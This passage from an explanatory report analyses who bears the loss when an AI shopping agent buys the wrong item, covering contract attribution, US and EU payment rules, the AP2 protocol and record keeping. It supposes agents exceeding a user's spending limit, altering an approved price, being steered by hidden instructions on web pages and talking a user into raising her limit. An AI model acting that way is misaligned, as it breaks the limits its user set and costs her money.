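The supplier chose the model, tested it and decided whether software or only a written instruction would enforce the spending limit. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?* questions whether individuals and small businesses with little technical knowledge should bear the consequences of errors they couldn't have foreseen, such as those caused by hidden instructions on a web page. Participants in the European Law Institute's webinar also discussed suppliers as the party best able to avoid the risk, along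 with the role of insurance. Unlike Mara, a supplier can spread the cost of rare errors across many customers.

Ayres and Balkin's approach could also make suppliers liable, because it would hold designers and hosts of AI systems to a standard of reasonable care. The main objection is that suppliers would charge more or offer fewer features if they had to pay for every disappointing purchase. Some purchases also disappoint because the user gave a vague instruction, such as "buy something nice", and the agent followed it.

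The best approach is probably to treat the seller's claim separately from the dispute between the user and the agent's supplier over who bears the loss. A seller that had no reason to suspect an error should be able to enforce the deal, because it could not have prevented the mistake. The supplier should pay when the agent breaks a clear limit that software could have checked, while the user should bear the ordinary risk of a vague instruction.

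### A €460 phone and a €400 limit

Suppose Mara's agent finds a refurbished phone at €460, although she told it to pay at most €400. The price is normal for that model. Neither her card nor the supplier's software blocks the payment.

In one version, the agent shows her the phone and the price, and she taps "approve". She is almost certainly bound. Her tap authorises this purchase and replaces the earlier limit, even if she had forgotten the limit or misread the price. Article 8 of the Model Law doesn't help her, because she can't reasonably claim that a price on her own screen was unexpected. Section 10 of UETA probably doesn't help either, because the screen gave her a chance to stop and she was dealing with her own agent, not the dealer's software.

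The answer changes if the screen showed €395 and the agent then ordered at €460. The buyer approved a different deal, so her tap adds little to the dealer's case that she is bound. She is in much the same position as if she had never been asked.

In the other version, the agent has standing authority and buys the phone at 3 a.m. without asking. Section 9 of UETA and Article 7 of the Model Law both attribute the order to her. Under Article 8, she can fairly argue that she couldn't reasonably have expected the agent to ignore an exact limit, though the dealer might reply that agents are known to overspend occasionally. She still loses if the dealer had no reason to know of the limit, and the dealer saw an ordinary buyer pay an ordinary price. Agency law would probably give the same result if a court found that she had made the agent appear authorized to pay whatever the shop charged.

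Her chances improve if the dealer had some warning. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, some buying agents revealed their budget to the seller. If Mara's agent had written "my user can pay at most €400" during the negotiation, the dealer's software would have received that limit before accepting €460. A court applying Article 8 could well decide that the dealer ought to have known, even though nobody there read the message. An absurd price would also help her, because a reasonable dealer would suspect an error if the agent paid €4,600 for a phone that normally sold for €460.

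Article 22 of the ELI Model Rules could lead to a different result. If breaking a stated limit is outside reasonable expectations, the purchase might not bind Mara, even though the dealer didn't know about the limit. Under current EU law, she can usually avoid this dispute by withdrawing within 14 days. She might also argue that an agent can't acknowledge the duty to pay, though the law on this is unsettled.

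At a normal price, Mara is probably bound to the dealer with or without her tap. The tap matters much more when the price is strange. Without it, a price of €4,600 gives her a strong argument for escaping the contract, but with it, the dealer can reply that a person saw the price and accepted it. The tap also weakens her claim against the supplier.

### Claims against the supplier

Mara's contract with the supplier is separate from the purchase, and the Model Law does not affect her claims under it. If the agent bought at €460 without asking, she can argue that the supplier promised an agent that would follow her limit and provided one that didn't. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, suggest that a user's instructions to an AI agent may become the main evidence of what the user intended, although they don't claim to have worked out the doctrine. Mara's instruction is central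 to her claim against the supplier, which received it, but has limited value against the dealer, which never saw it.

If she approved the €460 price, the supplier can reply that it gave her the chance to refuse. She could answer that the screen should have warned her the price was over her limit. That argument is reasonable, but a court might still find that her carelessness caused most of the loss.

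The supplier may try to exclude the claim in its terms. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that providers disclaim responsibility for purchases from other companies, but that a term placing all responsibility on the user may be unconscionable. Courts in the EU can also strike down unfair terms that exclude a consumer's rights when a business fails to perform.

Busch writes that EU consumer law gives little specific guidance on problems such as an agent exceeding its spending limit, and asks whether the rules on defective digital content provide enough protection. Under the 2019 Digital Content Directive, a digital service must match its description and perform as consumers can reasonably expect. An agent that ignores a clear limit arguably fails this test.

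But the directive's remedies are mainly to repair the service, reduce its price or end the contract. Refunding part of a €20 subscription doesn't cover the €60 Mara overspent. She needs damages to recover that money, and the directive leaves damages to national law. Even then, the supplier may argue that she lost nothing because she received a phone worth €460. Her best answer would be that she wanted to spend €400 and can only resell the phone for less than it cost.

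Product liability law is a poor fit for this kind of loss. The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It compensates people for injury, damaged property and destroyed data, but not for paying too much. American courts also tend to reject negligence claims for purely financial loss.

A firm can negotiate better terms in advance. The repair chain could require its supplier to enforce spending caps in software and to reimburse any amount above them. It should also check whether a general limit on the supplier's liability would restrict that reimbursement. A consumer who loses €60 will more often seek a refund from the bank or card company, whose rules don't require proof that the supplier was at fault.

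The counterparty may be the right party to sue if its own software gave false information. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after the death of a grandmother. The chatbot wrongly replied that travellers could apply for the discount after buying a ticket. The airline refused the discount and suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation.

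The tribunal held the airline liable because it had failed to take reasonable care that its chatbot's information was accurate, and Moffatt had relied on that information. It did not decide that the chatbot had agreed to a lower fare, though the case is sometimes described that way. Mara could use the same reasoning if the dealer's chatbot told her that a locked phone worked on every network, but it would not help her against the dealer if her own agent had ignored the limit.

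## Disputed charges and proof of what the user approved

If Mara's agent buys the wrong phone, she is more likely to call her bank or card company than to sue anyone. The bank has to work out whether she authorised the payment, not whether she has a contract with the dealer, and the two questions can have different answers.

Suppose Mara's agent validly buys a phone for €370, but the dealer charges an old card that she never allowed the agent to use. Her bank may have to refund the payment, but she still owes the dealer €370. If she instead approves a payment with her fingerprint, but the EU shop has mislabelled its order button, the contract doesn't bind her. Her bank generally doesn't have to refund the payment because she authorised it, so she must claim the money back from the shop.

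Payment rules handle theft most easily. A legal analysis on Mondaq calls a harder group of cases "misauthorized". In these cases, the user delegated something to a genuine agent and the seller received a valid order, but the user never wanted that purchase. Under each set of rules, the outcome depends largely on whether permission given in advance counts as permission for the specific payment.

### US bank accounts

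Regulation E is the federal rule on electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, including debit card payments. Under its definition, which BankersOnline's *Part 1005* reproduces, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it. However, the transfer doesn't count as unauthorised if the consumer gave that person the "access device", unless the consumer had already told the bank that the person's transfers were no longer authorised. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which issues the rule, defines an access device as a card, code or other means of access that the consumer may use to make transfers.

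The official commentary applies the exception to a family member or co-worker who exceeds the authority the consumer gave them. The consumer is fully liable until the consumer notifies the bank. A law firm's alert on Mondaq reaches the same result for AI agents. If Mara gives the supplier her debit card details and the agent pays €460 despite her €400 limit, her bank can treat the payment as authorised.

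It wouldn't help Mara much to argue that an AI agent isn't a "person". If the software is her tool, she initiated the payment herself, and if the supplier initiated it, she gave the supplier access. If she has the phone, she would also struggle to show that she received no benefit.

Telling the agent or its supplier to stop doesn't end this exposure, because the exception requires notice to the bank. A supplier's stop button should therefore also remind the user to notify the bank.

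The exception doesn't protect a bank when a fraudster tricks the consumer into sharing account details. According to the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, such a consumer has not furnished an access device. If Mara types her bank login into a fake shopping agent, the transfers that follow are unauthorised. This answer is harder to apply when a dishonest seller manipulates a genuine agent with hidden instructions, because Mara willingly gave her details to a real supplier.

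A consumer may bear part of the loss from an unauthorised transfer, depending mainly on how quickly they report it. But Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* explains that a bank can't impose any liability unless it first gave the consumer a summary of their liability, contact details for reporting a problem, and a list of the bank's business days.

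### US credit cards

Regulation Z gives credit card users more room to dispute charges. A charge is authorised if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. According to the alert on Mondaq, this arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions. As with the contract itself, much depends on whether the dealer had received Mara's limit.

A cardholder can also dispute an authorised charge if they did not accept the goods or the seller did not deliver them as agreed. Suppose the dealer's listing describes an unlocked phone, but the phone that arrives works on only one network. Mara can dispute the charge whether or not she approved the purchase. She has no such claim if the phone matches the listing and she simply dislikes the agent's choice.

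According to the alert, some customers will report such regrets as delivery problems. If the card company upholds a dispute after investigating, it credits the customer, and in practice the seller bears the loss. Sellers with many reversed charges, known as chargebacks, also risk penalties or losing their payment processor. A dealer that accepts agents' orders therefore has its own reason to want the user to see an accurate description before the agent buys.

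### Commercial transfers

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), which every US state has adopted, covers wire transfers and other commercial payment orders. A bank and its business customer can agree on a security procedure, such as a digital key or a code. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the payment order generally binds the customer even if nobody authorised it.

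Suppose the bicycle repair chain gives its agent the key its bank accepts, and the agent sends €20,000 to a wholesaler because it mistook a price per item for a price per pallet. The bank checks the key and pays. Under Article 4A, the chain can't recover the money from the bank merely because no manager approved the order. The chain has to claim from the wholesaler or the company that supplied the agent.

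The outcome may change if the procedure includes human approval. For example, the chain could agree with its bank that a second employee must confirm any payment above €5,000. Article 4A also requires the bank to follow the customer's written restrictions on payment orders. The chain cannot hold the bank to a limit that exists only in the agent's settings, so it should give the bank its limits in writing.

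### Payment authorisation in the EU

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), which sets the current rules, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank or other payment provider. Consent can cover a series of payments, so advance approval can count. But Mara's bank must have agreed to that form of consent, and her private instruction to an agent doesn't meet that requirement.

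For most electronic payments, the bank must also apply strong customer authentication, which means checking at least two of three things: something the customer knows (such as a password), something they have (a phone), and something they are (a fingerprint). For an online payment, the authentication must be linked to a specific amount and payee. Per-deal confirmation fits this requirement because Mara sees €370 and the dealer's name before she confirms.

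Standing authority fits badly with customer authentication, since Mara can't scan her fingerprint while she is asleep at 3 a.m. Some small or low-risk payments are exempt. Sellers can also initiate payments under a mandate, which the customer authenticates when setting it up and which lets the seller collect later payments without the customer taking part. This works for a monthly subscription, but Mara had no mandate with a dealer that her agent found on Thursday. The dealer would also have trouble arguing that she took no part in the payment if her own agent started it.

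PSD2 also gives payers a refund right that could matter a great deal for agents. It covers authorised payments initiated by or through the seller, including card payments. The payer can reclaim the money within eight weeks if the authorisation did not specify the exact amount and the charge was higher than they could reasonably have expected. A charge of €460 under a €400 instruction is a plausible case, but a charge of €370 is not. The payer's contract with the bank can exclude this right where the payer gave consent directly to the bank.

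A new Payment Services Regulation will replace most of these rules. A parliamentary committee has approved it, and a final vote is provisionally scheduled for 14 December 2026, according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026). Most of it would apply 21 months after it enters into force, probably between November 2028 and January 2029.

The Council of the European Union's April compromise text, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), keeps consent as the basis of authorisation. It adds that a payment is not authorised if a third party initiated or modified it without the user's consent. That wording could help Mara if she approved €395 and the agent changed the amount to €460, but the bank might reply that her own agent is not a third party.

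The payment provider would still have the burden of proof. Successful authentication would not necessarily prove that the customer authorised the payment, and the provider would have to ask the customer what happened before concluding that they had authorised it. The customer could report a problem up to 18 months after the money left the account. Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) describes a new refund right for consumers deceived by a fraudster impersonating their bank, but a genuine agent's bad purchase doesn't fit that description.

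Under the April text, payment providers would also have to let customers set spending limits, per payment or over a period. The provider would have to refuse any payment above the limit, and an increase made remotely would by default take effect only after four hours. When an agent has standing authority, this may be more useful than a refund right, because an agent that talked Mara into raising her limit still couldn't spend the extra money immediately.

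### What the Agent Payments Protocol records

Under all of these rules, someone eventually has to prove what the user approved. Google designed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) to produce that proof. In April 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body that develops authentication standards, took AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent as starting points for a shared standard. Kaushik, FIDO's chief technology officer, says that AP2 standardises how parties define and communicate consent, while Verifiable Intent standardises how they represent and verify it as evidence.

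The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses two signed records. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the seller, while the payment mandate covers the payment and goes to the companies that handle it. Each can be "closed", which ties it to one final basket, or "open", which sets limits for a purchase the agent has yet to find.

When the user is present, the process has these steps:

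1. The agent assembles a basket, and the seller signs it.
2. A "trusted surface", such as a confirmation screen, shows the user the basket and the payment. It must run on ordinary code, with no language model involved.
3. The user approves, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both closed mandates.
4. The payment company checks the payment mandate and releases a payment token.
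5. The seller checks that the approved basket matches the one it signed, then takes the payment and issues a receipt.

Each mandate contains a hash of the basket, a short code computed from the basket's contents. If anyone changes the price from €370 to €390 after Mara approves, the hash of the changed basket will no longer match the one in the mandate.

If the user will be absent at the time of purchase, they approve the limits beforehand. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* requires the agent to state how it has interpreted the user's request, and the user confirms by authenticating. The user's open mandates name the agent's digital key so that another agent can't use them, and the agent later signs the final basket with that key. The seller and the payment company each check the purchase against the limits relevant to them, again with ordinary code.

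| | User present | User absent |
|---|---|---|
| What the user approves | One basket and the payment for it | Limits on the purchase and the payment |
| Who approves the final basket | The user | The agent, using its own key |
| What the checkout mandate proves | Approval of these goods from this seller | Approval of the limits, and that the goods met them |
| What the payment mandate proves | Approval of this payment | Approval of a budget, and that the payment met it |

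The agent can't present a second basket under the same open mandate unless the first was rejected, which should stop it from buying two phones on one instruction. AP2 also recommends that the mandate expire as soon as the task allows.

When the user is absent, the record of what they approved is only as precise as the limits they set. AP2's standard limits on a basket are a list of permitted sellers and a list of acceptable items with quantities. These work well for "these shoes in red or blue", but "a good refurbished phone" is harder to express. Developers can add new types of limit, such as a minimum battery condition. If a seller can't tell whether its product meets the request, AP2 lets it bring the user back to confirm. A purchase under standing authority can therefore end up needing per-deal confirmation.

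Another weakness is that one version of the protocol uses the supplier's key for the signature instead of the user's. The signature then proves that the supplier vouched for Mara's approval, which is less convincing in a dispute between Mara and the supplier.

The seller holds the checkout mandate and the payment companies hold the payment mandate, so neither normally has the full record. In a dispute, someone has to bring the mandates and receipts together and check that the codes match. AP2 doesn't yet include an automated way to retrieve the checkout mandate, and it leaves others to decide how to handle disputes and how long to store the records.

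### Card network rules and the Legal Context Protocol

Visa and Mastercard have both issued rules or guidance in 2026 on payments made by AI agents. According to the alert on Mondaq, Visa requires companies that provide such payments to register with it, verify and authenticate the user's instruction, apply controls that match what the user delegated, and keep detailed transaction records. Under these rules, a supplier that accepts a €400 limit should enforce it in the payment system rather than leave it to the agent's judgement.

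Complying with a network's rules will probably protect a company from that network's fines, but a user can still claim that the supplier broke its contract or that the agent exceeded its authority. The rules also don't guarantee refunds for bad purchases. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* reported in November that American Express was the only credit card provider offering protection against incorrect AI purchases. The article recommends giving an agent a separate account with a limited balance, which caps the loss whatever the refund rules are.

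Payment records don't usually show which standard terms the agent accepted. In June, the American Arbitration Association, a large US provider of arbitration, launched the Legal Context Protocol with Integra Ledger and others (*AAA and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce*, 2026). PYMNTS reports that the protocol records the terms a seller offered and what the agent agreed to, and holds expensive or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them. The agent would therefore have standing authority to make other purchases, and the protocol would log the terms in both cases.

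The levels of the Legal Context Protocol differ greatly as evidence. In a draft from before the launch, the lowest level only requires a seller to publish its terms where an agent can find them, and going ahead with the purchase counts as consent. A court may still reject such consent for the same reason it may reject browsewrap. At the third level, the draft says, the records are meant to show that both parties consented. The fourth level adds how and where they will resolve disputes.

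The association would benefit if more contracts made by agents sent disputes to arbitration, but a reliable copy of the terms would still help both sides. If Mara's dealer changes its returns policy on Friday, the log can show which version her agent accepted on Thursday.

### The evidence to keep

Mara, the dealer, the supplier and the payment company each have only part of the evidence. The dealer may have a valid order but not know what Mara asked for, while the supplier has her instruction but may not have kept the dealer's terms. Whoever designs the process should decide in advance who keeps each record and how the others can get it.

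| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The user's instruction, word for word | What the user asked for |
| The limits, with the time of every change | Whether the agent exceeded them |
| The seller's terms as shown, not just a link | Which version the agent accepted |
| What the user saw before approving | Whether the approval covered the price, seller and terms |
| The times of approval and order | Whether anything changed in between |
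| The agent's version and settings | Whether a fault or update caused the mistake |
| All messages between the agent and the seller | What each side offered, and what the seller knew |

According to the alert on Mondaq, the record must establish what the consumer reviewed and authorised, when, and under what conditions, and a voice prompt or a ticked box isn't enough. A log entry reading "user approved" is also inadequate because it doesn't show what was on the screen. The supplier could save an image of the screen, or save the text and layout needed to reconstruct it.

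The supplier should also keep the original messages along with any summary, because a summary may leave out the line in which the agent revealed Mara's budget.

Under US consumer rules and in the EU, the bank generally has to prove that a customer authorised a disputed payment. A seller that wants to enforce a contract must prove that the contract exists. Good records therefore matter most to the businesses, but users should be able to download their own copies, since they may be making a claim against the supplier. The supplier should keep the records for at least the time allowed for payment disputes, though contract claims can arise years later. Because shopping logs reveal a lot about people, the supplier should restrict access to them and delete them when the storage period ends.

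### Mara disputes the charge

Suppose the phone costs €370 and works on only one network, which Mara doesn't use. She asks her bank or card company to return the money.

In the first version, she signed an approval of the exact basket on Wednesday evening. She can't credibly claim the payment was unauthorised under the US consumer rules or EU law, but the record may still help her. If the basket describes the phone as unlocked, it proves that the dealer delivered the wrong thing, and the dealer can't easily deny a description it signed. With a US credit card, she can dispute the charge as goods not delivered as agreed. In the EU, she would claim against the dealer, although the card network's chargeback rules might also help her. If the basket states that the phone is locked, her approval is strong evidence against her. If it doesn't mention networks, the listing and the messages become important.

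In the second version, Mara signed only a general limit on Monday, which allowed the agent to buy a refurbished phone for at most €400 by the end of the month. The agent signed the basket at 3 a.m. on Thursday. The price is within her limit, so the payment is probably authorised under US rules. In the EU, authorisation depends on whether her bank had agreed to accept consent in this form.

She might argue that an instruction to buy a phone obviously means one she can use. The alert on Mondaq gives a similar example, in which an agent books a connecting flight that meets every stated requirement but leaves only an hour to clear customs and recheck bags. Her argument is reasonable against the supplier, which could have asked which network she used, but weak against the bank, which saw only a payment within the agreed amount. She can still rely on the basket if the dealer described the phone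 as unlocked, because a claim that the phone was misdescribed doesn't depend on who approved the basket.

The two records lead to very different results if the dealer charges €460. A signed approval of a €460 basket almost certainly defeats her claim that the payment was unauthorised. But if her only signature is on the €400 limit, it becomes her best evidence:

- **US debit card:** She probably still loses against the bank, because she gave the supplier access to her account.
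- **US credit card:** She has a good argument that the agent lacked apparent authority if the signed limit reached the dealer with the order.
- **EU payment:** The bank must prove that she consented to €460, and the record shows consent only up to €400.

If the purchase was made through AP2, the dealer or the payment company should have rejected it, because the basket or the payment must meet the signed limits. If the payment went through anyway, whichever company had to check the price limit probably failed to do so. Even after a refund, Mara might still owe the dealer €460 under the contract if the dealer had no reason to know of her limit.

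### What signatures can't prove

A valid signature shows that someone used a particular key on a particular record and that nobody has changed the record since. It doesn't show that the person understood the record. In *Anumati*, Kadaboina (2026) describes building a system that recorded, for a consumer technology company, exactly which version of the terms each user had accepted and when. These records proved acceptance but gave no evidence that users understood the terms, and the median time on the acceptance screen was under four seconds.

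Kadaboina proposes a fuller record, in which an agent logs its reading of every clause in a policy and, before each action, notes which clause it checked and why it is going ahead. For Mara, such a log could show that her agent noticed an automatic-renewal clause and accepted it anyway, which would strengthen her claim against the supplier. But the log is the agent's own account of its reasoning, as Kadaboina acknowledges. It also can't show what Mara understood.

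A signature also cannot prove that the screen displayed what the user signed. AP2 requires a trusted surface for this reason, so the evidence is only as reliable as that software. A fingerprint scan proves only that someone with an enrolled finger touched the phone. If Mara's brother had enrolled his finger on her phone, his scan would produce the same record as hers.

Signatures also don't settle whether anyone validly granted the agent legal authority. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that current protocols can establish only that the agent had technical permission to act. If an apprentice at the repair chain connects an agent to the company card and signs a €5,000 limit, every code will match, even though the chain may never have allowed the apprentice to spend that much.

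The seller's signature has a similar limit. It proves that the dealer described the battery as being at 90%, but not that the description was true. Mara would need the phone itself, or a test of it, to prove it false.
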